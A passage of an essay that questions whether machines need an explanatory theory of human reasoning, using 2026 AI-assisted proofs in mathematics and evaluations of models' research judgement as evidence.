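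5. The learning method would therefore solve an NP-hard problem quickly, which almost all computer scientists believe is impossible.

The proof applies to a method that must succeed on any distribution. Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, objected in a 2024 reply that van Rooij and colleagues had no justification for treating human behaviour as if it could follow any distribution. The problem is hard because mathematicians can construct distributions whose patterns are extremely difficult to find. Real human behaviour comes from one particular distribution, or a family of similar ones, and its patterns may be much easier to find.

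Computing has many such cases. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities is NP-hard, but in 2006 researchers found a route through 85,900 locations and proved it was the shortest. They could do this because the locations came from the layout of a real microchip rather than being chosen to defeat their method.

Guerzhoy saw two obstacles to repairing the proof. First, somebody would have to define "humanlike" precisely enough to show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases. Second, the proof would have to account for inductive bias, the tendency of a given learning method to find some patterns more readily than others. A network that suits language may learn quickly from human text but fail completely on an artificial distribution of the same size. These objections do not refute the theorem, but they remove the reason for applying it to language models.

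Even if the theorem applied to people, it would be a poor argument for understanding them first. Psychologists also have to infer their theories from examples of behaviour, and in 2021 Patricia Rich, van Rooij and two colleagues argued that finding such theories is intractable in general. On their view, a builder who waits for a psychological theory may wait as long as Dr Ingenia.

### What machines proved in 2026

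Mathematics is a good test of these arguments because finding a difficult proof requires judgement that nobody has managed to describe. Wang could not explain how mathematicians decide which theorems are interesting, and Dreyfus listed advanced theorem proving among the activities that require intuition. In 2026, AI systems solved several famous problems, with varying amounts of human help.

The best known is the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. It concerns the prime numbers, which thin out irregularly among larger numbers. The formula Li(x) estimates how many primes there are up to x. For a million, it gives about 78,630, and the true number is 78,498. The hypothesis implies that the estimate is always fairly close, with an error of at most a constant times √x log x.

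In August, Anthropic reported that an employee had asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, which says that certain numbers, the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function, all lie on one line. Claude failed, but it made progress on a related problem. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the zeros lie on the line, and Claude drew on decades of their research to raise this to 67.2%.

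On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a full proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He wrote it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, the maintainers of Lean and its main mathematical library, Mathlib, certified that all 17 million lines were valid and proved the right statement (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that two independently written checking programs accepted the whole proof.

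Alpöge's contribution was essential. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, observed that this result, unlike other recent ones, seemed to need the expertise of the person guiding the model.

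People did less to find the proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had conjectured that when a quantum computer answers a yes-or-no question by reading parts of its input, an ordinary computer can get nearly the same answer for most inputs without reading vastly more. In early November, a research system built by the company Physical Superintelligence found a proof on the third day of a run, using an Anthropic model that is not public. Aaronson reported on his blog that Lean had checked the proof and that human experts had worked through and understood it.

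In October, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published a refutation of the 3SUM hypothesis. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The best methods took time roughly proportional to n², and for decades computer scientists assumed that nobody could reduce the exponent and based many other results on this assumption. An internal Anthropic model produced a proof that a smaller exponent is possible, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it. The exponent is now 1.9992. For a list of a million numbers, this would save only about 1% of the work, but it is enough to refute the hypothesis. The same paper refuted a similar assumption about finding the shortest routes between all the points in a network.

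The division of labour is less clear for another famous problem. In September, OpenAI announced that its internal model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem by proving that the standard equations for fluid motion can break down. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported rumours among mathematicians about where the proof came from, and OpenAI's denial of any wrongdoing. Until that dispute is settled, the other results are better evidence of what a model can contribute.

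Together, they refute the premise that people must explain a reasoning ability before they can build it, at least for mathematical discovery. Nobody has a theory of how mathematicians find deep proofs, and the engineers who trained these models needed neither such a theory nor the accurate model of a human mind that Landgrebe and Smith thought necessary.

Larson could reply that a proof is a chain of deductions, and that he never doubted machines could make deductions. But deduction only confirms that each step is valid. Finding the chain requires guessing which intermediate statements are true and useful before proving them, then dropping the guesses that fail. This is close to what Deutsch means by conjecture and criticism. It is less like explaining an observation about the world, because no program can confirm that such an explanation is right.

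The Riemann proof is also unusual evidence about the ceiling version of the claim. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, reported that the proof would fill more than 250,000 pages and that Alpöge had not yet written a conventional paper. Experts could make no sense of the short sketch he published, and one told Quanta Magazine that only the Lean version gave anyone a reason to take it seriously. Alpöge expects mathematicians to simplify the argument greatly. For now, the theorem is certain but hardly anyone can explain why it is true, which would be strange if machine reasoning could not get ahead of human understanding.

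All these systems nevertheless started from human mathematics. When an OpenAI model disproved another well-known conjecture in May, the mathematician Tim Gowers pointed out that it had used some highly non-trivial work by people, but he thought no human deserved credit for the solution itself. Most human mathematicians also learn their methods from others and get credit for what they add.

### Choosing problems and judging research

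In each of these cases, people had already stated the problem exactly, and everyone agreed it was worth solving. A researcher usually has to find a worthwhile question and then decide which of many results matter. Models did much worse when Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested them on this kind of work.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI (2026) gave six recent models tasks from its own work and had people grade the results by the standard it sets for employees. No model reached that standard on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. On the research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people. However, two Claude models analysed a data centre as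 well as a contractor would.

This work comes from one organisation, the people who graded it had definite preferences, and a score of 82% is close to adequate. But the particular failures fit Deutsch's argument well, because he would expect a system without real creativity to recombine old ideas and to criticise its own guesses poorly.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured judgement more directly with a test called TASTE, in which models read 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and chose the better one in each pair. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, while the researchers estimated that a human expert would agree 77% of the time. With 92 pairs, random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% nineteen times out of twenty, so the best model was barely distinguishable from guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models, two scored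 near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

The experts can be wrong about which research will succeed, and the 77% estimate implies that they often disagree with one another. Still, the November result counts against the expectation that research judgement will improve automatically as models get better at mathematics, because GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models available, did no better than its predecessors.

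Nobody can yet explain creativity or good judgement, but it is doubtful whether this means that nobody can build them. Dreyfus drew such a conclusion about translation and Larson about common-sense questions, and in both cases engineers got much further by training models than these arguments implied was possible. Judging research may be different, because it can take years to find out whether a proposal was good, which makes it hard to reward a model for choosing well. A theory of judgement would be one way to make up for this shortage of reliable feedback. But scientists learn to judge research without such a theory, by seeing many projects succeed and fail and by working with people whose judgement is better than their own. Nobody has shown that a machine could not learn from similar experience.

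Deutsch has since described what would change his mind. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he holds that human thinking is mainly about choosing motivations, and that nobody can test for general intelligence as they would test a piece of software. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked him about a future model that solved quantum gravity, the problem of reconciling quantum theory with Einstein's theory of gravity. Deutsch agreed that this would convince him if the model could also explain why it had chosen that problem and how it had solved it. This is a considerable concession, because the test doesn't require anyone to have explained creativity beforehand. The Riemann proof would not pass the test, because the problem was chosen by Alpöge, who had been drawn to it since he was a student.
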